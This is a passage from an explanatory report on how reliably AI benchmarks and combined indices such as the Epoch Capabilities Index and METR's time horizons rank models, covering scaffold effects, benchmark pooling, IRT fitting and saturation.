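| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

USACO and Online-Mind2Web have by far the most tasks but are in the bottom half of the table. Adding tasks would improve reliability most on τ-bench Airline, where it could rise by 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, the ranking of models depends so much on the scaffold that thousands of extra tasks would hardly change the benchmark's reliability.

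The same nine benchmarks rank complete systems (a model together with its scaffold) with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994. Someone choosing between finished products can therefore rely on these rankings much more than someone trying to identify the best underlying model. A scaffold that suits one model particularly well is an advantage for the buyer rather than an error.

The ceilings for individual benchmarks are rough estimates because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. On USACO, only one of the 13 models ran with both scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between rankings from two scaffolds is 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. Restriction of range applies here too, so all these figures would be lower for a group of closely matched frontier models.

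### What pooling different benchmarks adds

Suppose an evaluator can afford N tasks in total and spreads them evenly over k benchmarks. Since N = kn, the error becomes

0.130/a + (0.270 + 0.303/a)/k + (0.774 + 3.290/a)/N

Spreading the tasks across more benchmarks reduces the middle term and does not change the others. With 100 tasks and one scaffold, reliability is 0.45 if all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.72 if they come from nine. Hardy and colleagues' own projection, which accounts for uncertainty in the estimates, rises from about 0.44 to 0.75 with the same number of tasks. A smaller analysis of the Harbor-Index, a curated collection of agent tasks, showed the same general pattern.

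Adding benchmarks can't remove the scaffold term, however. With a single scaffold, reliability would reach only 0.82 even with unlimited benchmarks and tasks. Nine benchmarks with three scaffolds could reach 0.88 if each benchmark had enough tasks. An evaluator who already has a fairly broad suite may therefore gain more from a second scaffold than from a tenth benchmark.

The researchers calculated costs from the leaderboard's recorded prices. The full set of evaluations cost more than $47,000. Spreading the tasks evenly would give comparable reliability for about $19,000, because some of the larger benchmarks have many more tasks than are necessary for the ranking. If a reliability of about 0.71 is enough, 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144, a saving of 83%. These savings come from using fewer tasks in each benchmark while keeping all nine. The calculations exclude the work of setting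 up a new benchmark, which can be considerable for agents that need websites, databases or software environments.

Hardy and colleagues found evidence that many of the tasks are dispensable. They drew 500 random subsets of the tasks and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking on all the data. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.932 with 15 tasks per benchmark and 0.976 with 30. But 30 tasks are nearly all of AssistantBench and more than half of three other benchmarks, so the larger subsets overlap heavily with the full data. The researchers claim only that the subsets retain information about the full ranking, not that the full ranking is correct.

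The calculation treats all benchmarks as equally informative, which they are not. When the researchers removed one benchmark at a time and refitted the model, most removals changed little. Removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced the reliability of the pooled ranking the most, lowering the ratio of signal to error below 2, which corresponds to a reliability below 0.67. CORE-Bench Hard has only 45 tasks, but it separates the models unusually well, especially with the scaffold its developers built for it. Two rankings based on eight benchmarks each could therefore differ considerably in reliability, depending on whether they include CORE-Bench Hard.

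### Agreement with held-out benchmarks

Subsets overlap with the full suite, so a better test is to compare the ranking with benchmarks that were not used to produce it. Hardy and colleagues compared the leaderboard with four outside benchmarks, first removing its versions of SWE-bench and τ-bench for comparisons with the related outside benchmarks. The strengths estimated by their statistical model had a mean Kendall correlation of 0.789 with the outside results, compared with 0.463 for plain averages of the leaderboard scores.

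Both rankings use the same diverse benchmarks and differ only in how they combine the scores, so comparing them doesn't show that task diversity makes rankings generalise better, although Hardy and colleagues present it as evidence of this. Showing a benefit of diversity would require comparing rankings from few benchmarks with rankings from many. The comparison does suggest that plain averages work poorly when models have been tested on different benchmarks with different scaffolds, as they have on this leaderboard.

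Even that result is uncertain, because few models appear in both places. The largest difference, 0.867 against 0.333 on τ²-bench, comes from six models. The estimated strengths put 14 of the 15 pairs of these models in the right order, and the plain averages put 10. On two other benchmarks, with seven models each, the difference is three pairs. SWE-bench Verified has 20 models and the smallest difference. The estimated strengths did better on all four benchmarks, and removing any single model never reversed the result. But the 95% interval for the difference includes zero on all four.

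### The case against counting benchmarks

Concern that rankings depend on the choice of tasks predates today's agents. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues named the problem in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) and showed on several widely used benchmark suites that choosing different tasks could considerably change which method ranked highest. A researcher could therefore win or lose partly because of which tasks the field favoured at the time.

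Oh (2026) argues in *Position* that adding tasks often doesn't solve the problem, because tasks are seldom independent. Benchmarks share design choices, data sources and evaluation methods, so a new task may repeat much of the evidence from the old ones.

Oh compared the leading models on ten leaderboards in pairs, using up to 20 models per leaderboard. Oh calls a comparison fragile if the model with the better mean score fails any of three tests. The model must win on more than 60% of the tasks, its average lead must exceed 0.2 standard deviations of the task-by-task differences, and it must keep its lead no matter which tasks are removed, up to a fifth of the total.

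The share of fragile comparisons doesn't consistently fall as the number of tasks rises. It was 39% on a version of MMLU with 57 subjects, 46% on a speech-recognition leaderboard with 8 datasets, and 62% on a time-series leaderboard with 72. Scoring the same models on the same time-series datasets by squared instead of absolute error raised the share to 75%, because a few datasets with very large errors then dominated the mean. On MMLU, the failure rates stayed about the same whether Oh used 7 subjects or all 57.

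That last result is weaker evidence against adding tasks than it looks. The three tests use a share of wins, a share of removed tasks, and a lead divided by the spread between tasks, none of which should systematically improve as the number of tasks grows. The average lead does become more precise. In an ordinary paired test, the test statistic is Oh's standardised lead multiplied by √k, where k is the number of tasks. A standardised lead of 0.2 gives a test statistic of 0.5 with 7 tasks and 1.5 with 57, and becomes significant at the 5% level with about 100. So a model can have a well-established average lead even though it loses on many individual tasks. Oh is right that such a model shouldn't be described as better across all tasks, but that concerns what the lead means, not whether more tasks measure it more precisely.

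Oh also argues that if tasks were independent, the ranking would stay stable across subsets. But if scores on different benchmarks were entirely independent, two separate sets of five benchmarks would give unrelated rankings. With a correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks, the mean scores on the two sets would correlate at 0.91. Even if the scores were correlated and only the errors were independent, small subsets would still rank models differently by chance. Unstable subset rankings therefore can't show that tasks are dependent, and a suite full of near-copies would easily produce stable ones.

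The part of the argument about error correlation holds up. MMLU's 57 subjects share one multiple-choice format, so adding a 58th is more like adding tasks to one of Hardy and colleagues' benchmarks than adding a new kind of test.

### Diversity and stability

Choosing more diverse tasks, as an evaluator might if similar tasks add little, can make rankings less stable. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats tasks as voters and models as candidates. It defines diversity as how much tasks disagree about the ranking of models, and sensitivity as how much the overall ranking shifts after changes that should be irrelevant. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks, Zhang and Hardt found that greater diversity went with greater sensitivity.

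A change in the scoring rule can reverse two models' average ranking even when their order on each task stays the same. For example, if model A leads model B by 10 points on one task and trails by 8 on another, A is ahead by 1 point on average. If the new rule shrinks all differences on the first task by a quarter, A's lead there falls to 7.5 points and B moves ahead overall. If A led on both tasks, this kind of rescaling could not put B ahead.

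Combining ranks avoids the problem of scale, but the result then depends on which other models are included. Suppose A beats B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. If they are the only models, A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Now add two models that rank below both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's average rank worsens to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B moves into first place even though neither model's results have changed. The fNIRSAtlas ranking also uses average ranks, so adding more classifiers could reorder the existing ones.

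Zhang and Hardt's result is compatible with the gain from pooling, even though pooling brings in the disagreement that makes a ranking sensitive. A more diverse suite is less reliable at any given size, but it gains more from each added benchmark. In Hardy and colleagues' model, the variances 0.270 and 0.303 represent disagreement between benchmarks. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks, doubling both variances would lower reliability from 0.46 to 0.32 for a single benchmark and from 0.76 to 0.70 for nine.

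A ranking based on a single benchmark may be very stable simply because there are no other results to conflict with it, so its stability is little evidence that it reflects general ability. A ranking based on nine diverse benchmarks is probably a more accurate measure of general ability, but the evaluator has to choose weights and scales, and the order of models with similar results may depend on those choices.

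### When fewer tasks predict better

Developers often have to judge a model while it is still in training, when part of a large set of tasks can be a more reliable guide than the whole set. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman et al., 2025) studied how well benchmark results from small models predict which of two larger models will be better. It defines signal as how far apart a benchmark spreads models' scores, and noise as how much one model's score fluctuates between checkpoints (copies saved during training) near the end of a run. Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio gave more reliable predictions, and filtering out noisy subtasks made benchmarks with many subtasks more reliable.

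A made-up example shows how removing tasks can make an index better at separating two models. Five tasks each separate the models by 10 points, and each has noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. Their mean separates the models by 10 points with noise of 0.9, a ratio of 11. Five more tasks are too hard for both models, so they don't separate them, and each has noise of 4 points. The mean of all ten tasks separates the models by 5 points with noise of 1.0, so the ratio falls to 5. Even if the added tasks had noise of only 2 points each, the ratio would fall to 8, because an unweighted mean gives half its weight to tasks that don't separate the models.

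Seven of the 23 tasks in the brain-signal benchmark did little to separate the classifiers. Two of these were emotion-recognition tasks, on which the best classifiers were right just over 27% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo offer an optional set of 16 tasks that leaves out all seven, but they still recommend the full benchmark for broader evaluation.

A task's signal depends on the models being tested, so a filter chosen this year may discard tasks that would separate next year's models. Like run-to-run variance, the signal-to-noise ratio can't show whether the remaining tasks cover what the evaluator wants to measure. Filtering is safest when the evaluator has a separate target to check it against, as Heineman and colleagues had in their larger models.

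## How an index combines benchmarks taken by different models

An evaluator can only filter or reweight benchmarks that the models have taken. Over a period of several years, most models have not taken most of the benchmarks, because developers withdraw old models before new tests exist and few people pay to run a new model on a test that earlier models already solved. A plain mean of the available scores therefore compares models on different tests.

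Epoch AI has published scores on three mathematics benchmarks of very different difficulty: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath (much harder problems). Meta's Llama 2-70B, released in July 2023, has a score only on GSM8K, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, has scores only on the other two.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | Mean of available scores | ECI |
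|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | none | none | 70% | 117 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | none | 87% | 25% | 56% | 150 |

The plain mean puts Llama 2-70B 14 points ahead of GPT-5, but only because GPT-5 was tested on FrontierMath, a harder benchmark. Without that result, GPT-5 would have a mean of 87% and a comfortable lead. The comparison can't be restricted to shared benchmarks, because the two models have none in common. Counting missing scores as zero puts GPT-5 ahead, 37% to 23%, but this method rewards a model for taking more tests.

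Models that took both old and new tests let an index compare models that took only one or the other. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, so the competition problems in OTIS Mock AIME are far harder. GPT-4 beat Llama 2-70B on GSM8K, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4 on OTIS Mock AIME. If both tests measure the same ability, GPT-5 ranks above Llama 2-70B.

The size of the gap in difficulty is harder to establish. Five models in these data took both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and all five scored at least 82% on the first and at most 7% on the second. These scores are compatible with a wide range of gaps. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty narrow that range. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that a wider range of difficulties makes ECI estimates more precise, and Epoch has added a set of older benchmarks to the index. An extra benchmark can therefore improve the index even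 if it would be trivial for today's best models.

### The formula and the fit

The ECI uses a formula from IRT to turn these overlaps into a scale. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch publishes C as the model's ECI. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the expected score rises around that point. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles).

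| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Suppose a score on either benchmark has a random error of 10 percentage points. Near the midpoint, one ECI point changes the expected score by 2 percentage points on WeirdML and by about 5 on ARC-AGI. The same error therefore corresponds to 5 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 2 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI should get roughly seven times the weight when the fit estimates a model's capability. ARC-AGI loses this advantage for models far from 145, because its curve flattens sooner. The ECI's weights thus follow from the slopes and the noise and differ from model to model, whereas the evaluator chooses the weights in a weighted mean.

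Epoch has to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, because each depends on the others. A benchmark looks hard if capable models do badly on it, but those models look capable because they do well on hard benchmarks. The Bayesian fit starts from broad assumptions about every unknown and finds the combinations of values that could plausibly have produced the scores. It uses no release dates or training budgets, so any upward trend in the ECI comes from the benchmark results.

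The fit also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark. If a benchmark's noise level is σ and a model's expected score is μ, the standard deviation of the actual score is

2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

With σ = 0.1, the noise is 10 percentage points for a model with an expected score of 50% and 6 points for one with an expected score of 90%. A benchmark whose scores fall far from the curve gets a high σ and counts for less. When a benchmark has few scores, the fit estimates its slope and noise partly from the values typical of the other benchmarks.

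For each model, Epoch publishes the mean of its plausible capability values and a 90% credible interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the statistical model is right, the true value has a 90% chance of falling within the interval. The noise term includes both a model's particular strength on a benchmark (b in the variance formula above) and the randomness of its answers (e). The interval is therefore better for judging general capability than the short VTAB intervals, which ignored b. But the fit treats a model's deviations on different benchmarks as independent, so an error shared across benchmarks (s) shifts the model's estimated capability without widening the interval.

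Epoch includes a model in the index only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. A model with twenty scores near zero and three in the middle would be excluded, since the twenty show little except that the tests were too hard. Once a model qualifies, Epoch keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones. Four is a low minimum, so a model with only four useful scores needs a wider interval around its position than one with twenty.

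### The Rosetta Stone version

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch and Google DeepMind. They fitted the same curve more simply, by choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values. They didn't estimate a separate noise level for each benchmark. Their data comprised 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores in a complete table, and each model had at least four scores.

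The error bars in the paper came from a sensitivity analysis. The researchers shifted one model's capability until the error of the fit rose by 5%, and the bar showed the size of that shift. Longer bars indicate estimates that the data constrain only weakly. Unlike the current credible intervals, the bars don't give the probability, under the statistical model's assumptions, that the true value lies within them.

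Ho and colleagues also tested whether the combined score predicts METR's time horizons, which are not part of the index. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and used it to predict the time horizons of the rest from their capability scores, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect prediction). GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Six individual benchmarks did better than the index, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data. These results are decent evidence that combining benchmarks helps, although the comparison somewhat favors the index because it covers a wider range of models, which raises correlations.

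### What a point on the scale means

The scores alone can't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so every predicted score stays the same. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes doesn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the original GPT-4 scored 1.60.

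Epoch sets the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. If Epoch had fixed GPT-5 at 140, every gap between models would be half as large, and progress of 15 points a year would become 7.5.

Epoch applies the two anchors separately to each plausible combination of values, so the anchor models' scores have no uncertainty. The anchor models' measurement errors instead affect the intervals of all the other models, especially those far above 150. For example, if the fit overestimated the gap between the anchors by 5%, a model that should be at 170 would appear at about 168, while one that should be at 135 would move by only a quarter of a point.

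The slope ratio, which is the rate of improvement in a late period divided by the rate in an earlier one, describes a change of pace better than absolute slopes, which Epoch calls meaningless. The ratio is the same whichever numbers Epoch gives the anchors.

The ratio still depends on the shape of the scale. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions also determine the intervals, so a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same increment as one from 85 to 100. Replacing C with a quantity that doubles every ten ECI points, and rewriting the formula to match, leaves the predicted scores unchanged but turns steady progress on the ECI into accelerating progress on the new scale. No benchmark result could therefore decide between the two scales. The ECI's scale has the advantage that equal steps in capability produce roughly equal steps in score on a benchmark of middling difficulty.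 That makes it a sensible convention, but any claim about acceleration on the ECI depends on it.

### How coverage affects precision

A model's position on a fitted scale also depends on how many tests it took. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a similar scale to measure how quickly AI is getting cheaper for a given level of capability. The scale uses 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Zhu expected the best models to have the least precise estimates because they are closest to saturating the tests.

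Instead, the median standard error fell from 0.187 in the weakest fifth of models to 0.084 in the strongest fifth. Zhu could explain 13% of the variation in standard errors before accounting for the number of scores per model, and 69% after. Companies and leaderboards test frontier models on more benchmarks, and Epoch AI also prioritizes them, so its coverage of smaller models is patchier.

Reducing a model's error by a factor of 2.2 would take about five times as many scores if every score were equally informative. Adding benchmarks therefore helps only the models tested on them. If an evaluator runs ten new tests on this year's releases, the estimates for those models will become more precise, while those for older models will remain as uncertain as before. In Zhu's data, the median standard error was about twice as large for models released in 2024 as for those released in 2026 (0.197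 against 0.097), so the early part of a trend may be less certain than the late part.

The spacing between models can be wrong even when the standard error is small. Zhu's scale uses ten older benchmarks to connect models from before and after July 2024. Six of them behaved differently for models released in different years, which could be a sign of contamination, although models from different years also differ in other ways. When Zhu refitted the scale without those six, the new ranking had a 0.998 correlation with the old one. But the refit also reduced the estimated annual fall in quality-adjusted prices from 0.89 to 0.38 in logarithms, or from about 59% to 32% a year, when Zhu took the capability estimates at face value.

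Two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error gave a clear slowdown of this kind. The third, which was chosen in advance, gave a smaller change whose interval included zero. The average capability of models on sale rose by almost the same amount on both scales, 1.48 and 1.55 standard deviations, so the result does not show that a capability trend would slow by half. The main change was in how strongly price rose with capability, which depends on the distances between individual models as well as their order.

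### One capability or several

The ECI can compensate for missing tests only if a model's ability on the tests it took is a good predictor of its ability on the ones it missed. It makes the strongest version of this assumption by giving each model a single capability score. Ho and colleagues say the assumption is false, but they adopted it to see how well the simplest model would work. That model fits fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks that have more than 40 scores. The exceptions differ by model family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

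Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that vary most between models. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave all benchmarks positive weights. A second, borderline significant component was high for models that were good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and some mathematics. The five models with the highest values on it were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

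A dominant first component has two possible explanations, which Epoch calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Both produce similar benchmark scores, though Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent case. This matters for a long-running index because, in the contingent case, the correlations between benchmarks could weaken as soon as developers started to specialise.

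Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran two tests on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard that gave different answers. The main analysis used 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. In the structural test, the first factor accounted for as much variance as 9.5 benchmarks. The second accounted for as much as 0.9 benchmarks, less than the roughly 1.6 that random data could produce, so Zhu kept one factor, following a rule fixed in advance. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first still accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share.

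In the other test, Zhu hid one of four benchmarks meant to represent paid work and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple mean of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with linear models, which predicted best, but with decision-tree methods the mean did better than the factors. Three factors also helped to predict most of the other eight benchmarks. The results of the two tests are compatible, because a second ability can be too weak to count as a factor among 96 models and still improve predictions a little. Combining these benchmarks into one number therefore loses some information, but apparently not much.

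Allowing more abilities brings back the problem of missing data. A four-axis version of the ECI gives each model separate abilities for abstract puzzles, science, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It also includes human test-takers. A single scale fits them badly, because most people score nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite. Four axes predicted left-out scores much better than one. But only about 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated fits produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, including that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. That assumption may be reasonable for comparing abilities, but it builds some progress into the estimates, which is a problem when measuring the rate of progress.

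### Unbalanced suites and separate scores

If models have several abilities, a single score depends on how many benchmarks test each one. Suppose model A has an ability of 160 in mathematics and 150 in coding, and model B has 152 in mathematics and 160 in coding. With two equally informative benchmarks of each kind, A scores about 155 and B about 156. If the evaluator adds four more mathematics benchmarks, A scores 157.5 and B scores 154. The published intervals would probably also narrow, because the fit treats the results as eight independent scores instead of four.

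A fitted scale can reinforce an imbalance in the number of benchmarks per subject. If the suite has many mathematics benchmarks, the estimated capability tracks mathematical ability more closely. Coding scores then differ more from their predicted values, so the fit may treat the coding benchmarks as noisier and give them even less weight. Artificial Analysis avoids this by fixing each category's share at a quarter, but it still has to choose the categories.

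Gaps in coverage cause the same kind of error for individual models. If a developer publishes only mathematics results for a model unusually good at mathematics, the fit adjusts for the difficulty of those tests but not for the model's specialisation. Epoch runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards partly to limit such cherry-picking.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which can show that a model is stronger in one field than in others. For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model at 160, and less well elsewhere. The general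 index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch adds 34 and runs a separate joint fit for that field.

A score for one field is less precise because it may rest on only two benchmarks, the minimum Epoch requires. With the made-up errors from the earlier variance example (1 point for s, 5 for b and 2 for e), a mean of twelve benchmarks estimates general capability with an error of 1.8 points, and a mean of two with an error of 3.9. The loss of precision should be somewhat smaller for a mathematics score, because a special strength in mathematics is then part of what the evaluator wants to measure rather than an error.

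Two benchmarks are also too few for a good error bar. Epoch calculates the 90% interval by bootstrapping a model's scores within the field and combining the result with the uncertainty in the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes. When a model has only two scores, half of the bootstrap samples contain one benchmark twice and omit the other. The interval then depends heavily on how far the two results disagree, and it could be misleadingly narrow if both benchmarks share an error.

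The separate scores also can't show which field has improved fastest over the years, because Epoch rescales every field to the same two anchors, which makes them all rise at about the same overall pace. The scores can still reveal a sudden jump, or a family of models that has pulled ahead in one field. Comparing long-term progress in mathematics and software engineering would require a scale that doesn't force the two to rise at the same pace.

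## How saturated benchmarks weaken an index and bend its curve

A count of benchmarks can also overstate how much an evaluator knows about the newest models, because an index can include dozens of benchmarks but only a few that separate the leading models. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A much better model would have had almost the same scores.

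### How much information a score contains

The curve and noise model that Epoch AI uses for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) make it possible to calculate how much a score reveals about a model's capability. Let p be the model's expected score. One extra point of capability raises that score by about slope × p(1 − p). The score's standard deviation is 2 × noise × √(p(1 − p)), where "noise" is the benchmark's standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. Dividing the first quantity by the second and squaring the result gives the approximate information in the score:

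slope² × p(1 − p) / (4 × noise²)

Information is 1 divided by the variance of the capability estimate. If benchmarks have independent errors, their information can be summed. The last column of the table assumes a slope of 0.2 and noise of 10 percentage points, both plausible for the ECI.

| Expected score | Information compared with 50% | Error of an estimate from this benchmark alone |
|---|---|---|
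| 50% | 100% | 2.0 ECI points |
| 80% | 64% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 36% | 3.3 |
| 95% | 19% | 4.6 |
| 99% | 4% | 10.1 |

The values are the same at the low end of the scale, so a benchmark where a model scores 5% is as uninformative as one where it scores 95%.

Suppose a new model takes forty equally steep and equally noisy benchmarks, and scores 99% on thirty of them and 50% on the other ten. Together, the forty provide as much information about the model as 11.2 benchmarks at 50%, and the thirty saturated ones contribute only 1.2 of that. For an older model that scores 50% on the thirty and 1% on the ten, the same suite provides as much information as 30.4 benchmarks at 50%. Extra tests can outweigh the new model's disadvantage if the strongest models haven't saturated them. This happened in Zhu's data, where the strongest models had the most precise estimates.

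By this measure, Astra's 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 contains 8% as much information as a score of 50%. Its 100% on ExploitBench would add almost nothing, because Epoch replaces perfect scores, which its noise model can't handle, with 99.9%. Epoch's rule that a model needs four scores between 10% and 90% is a sensible but fairly weak safeguard, because four scores of 90% contain only as much information as 1.4 scores of 50%.

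The formula probably overstates how much information saturated benchmarks provide, because it assumes that noise shrinks near the ends of the scale. If the noise stayed constant, a benchmark at 95% would provide 3.6% of the information of one at 50%, instead of 19%, and the error of the estimate would be 5.3 times as large, instead of 2.3 times. The true values probably lie between these and vary by benchmark. Randomness in a model's answers shrinks when the model gets nearly everything right, but errors from contamination or a faulty grader may not.

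A steep benchmark also loses its value sooner than a shallow one. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would be seven times as informative for a model at 145, but that advantage would be gone by 163. At 170, WeirdML would be nearly three times as informative, because a model there is expected to score 99.4% on ARC-AGI and 88% on WeirdML. Benchmark designers face a similar tradeoff when they write questions. Questions that are all about equally hard separate models very well for a short time, while a wide range of difficulty gives less precision for longer.

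### How steady progress comes to look uneven

Saturation also distorts the measured pace of progress. Suppose the best model's capability grows by 10 points a year, from 120 to 160, and every benchmark has a slope of 0.2. The table compares a single benchmark of difficulty 140 with the plain mean of five benchmarks of difficulty 120, 130, 140, 150 and 160.

| Year | Capability | One benchmark | Gain | Mean of five | Gain |
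|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 2% | | 13% | |
| 1 | 130 | 12% | 10 points | 30% | 18 points |
| 2 | 140 | 50% | 38 | 50% | 20 |
| 3 | 150 | 88% | 38 | 70% | 20 |
| 4 | 160 | 98% | 10 | 87% | 18 |

Someone who saw only the single benchmark would conclude that progress nearly quadrupled in the second year and collapsed in the fourth. The mean of the five benchmarks correctly shows almost steady progress. It is more accurate because the benchmarks vary in difficulty, not because there are five of them. Five benchmarks that all had a difficulty of 140 would produce the same misleading curve as one, but with less noise, which would make the false acceleration look more convincing.

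Using benchmarks of varying difficulty only postpones the problem. Even if capability kept growing by 10 points a year, the mean score on the five benchmarks would rise by 10 percentage points in the fifth year but only 2 in the sixth.

MMLU, a general-knowledge test, followed the upper half of such a curve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. The score rose only 3.8 points between 2023 and 2025, but few people would conclude that language models barely improved in that time.

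A fitted scale like the ECI can undo this flattening, because it counts a small gain near the top as a larger step in capability, but only if the maximum score is set correctly. Lee notes that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. With a slope of 0.2, the rise from 86.4% to 90.2% is worth 1.9 points of capability if the maximum is 100%, and 4.0 points if it is 93.5%. Assuming a maximum of 100% also distorts the information formula, which would give MMLU 26% of its peak information for a model at 93%, when the true figure is close to zero.

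In a plain mean, a saturated benchmark can distort the trend without doing much harm to the ranking. For example, two models that are 2 ECI points apart might score around 50% on one benchmark, with a gap of 10 percentage points between them. If the evaluator adds a benchmark on which both score about 99%, the gap in the mean falls to about 5 points. Under Epoch's noise model, the error of the mean also falls by about half, so the evaluator can still tell the models apart about as well as before, but progress measured in index points is halved.

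### METR's shortage of long tasks

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, so saturation affects it differently. METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to how long the task takes a skilled human, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the horizon falls near or beyond the length of the longest task in the data. The estimate then depends on a few results, and its error bar becomes very wide.

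Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. One more success on those five tasks raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

The problem was already visible with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. His colleague David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, and Lee argues that its score helped make progress seem to accelerate, which might be a statistical artifact.

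METR (2026) had only just enlarged the suite in January, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for the models of the time much more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's progress report of February 2026 already described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

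Long tasks are expensive to add because METR pays people to complete them. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part. Timing one person on each of ten such tasks would cost at least $80,000 and show very little about how much people's times vary.

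*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new measurements that METR released in November 2026. The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. Estimating how long a task would take is much cheaper than paying someone to do it, but if the estimates for long tasks are too high, the best models' time horizons will be too high too.

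The update also added open-ended tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. This shows something models can't yet do, but the task won't help rank them until at least one succeeds.

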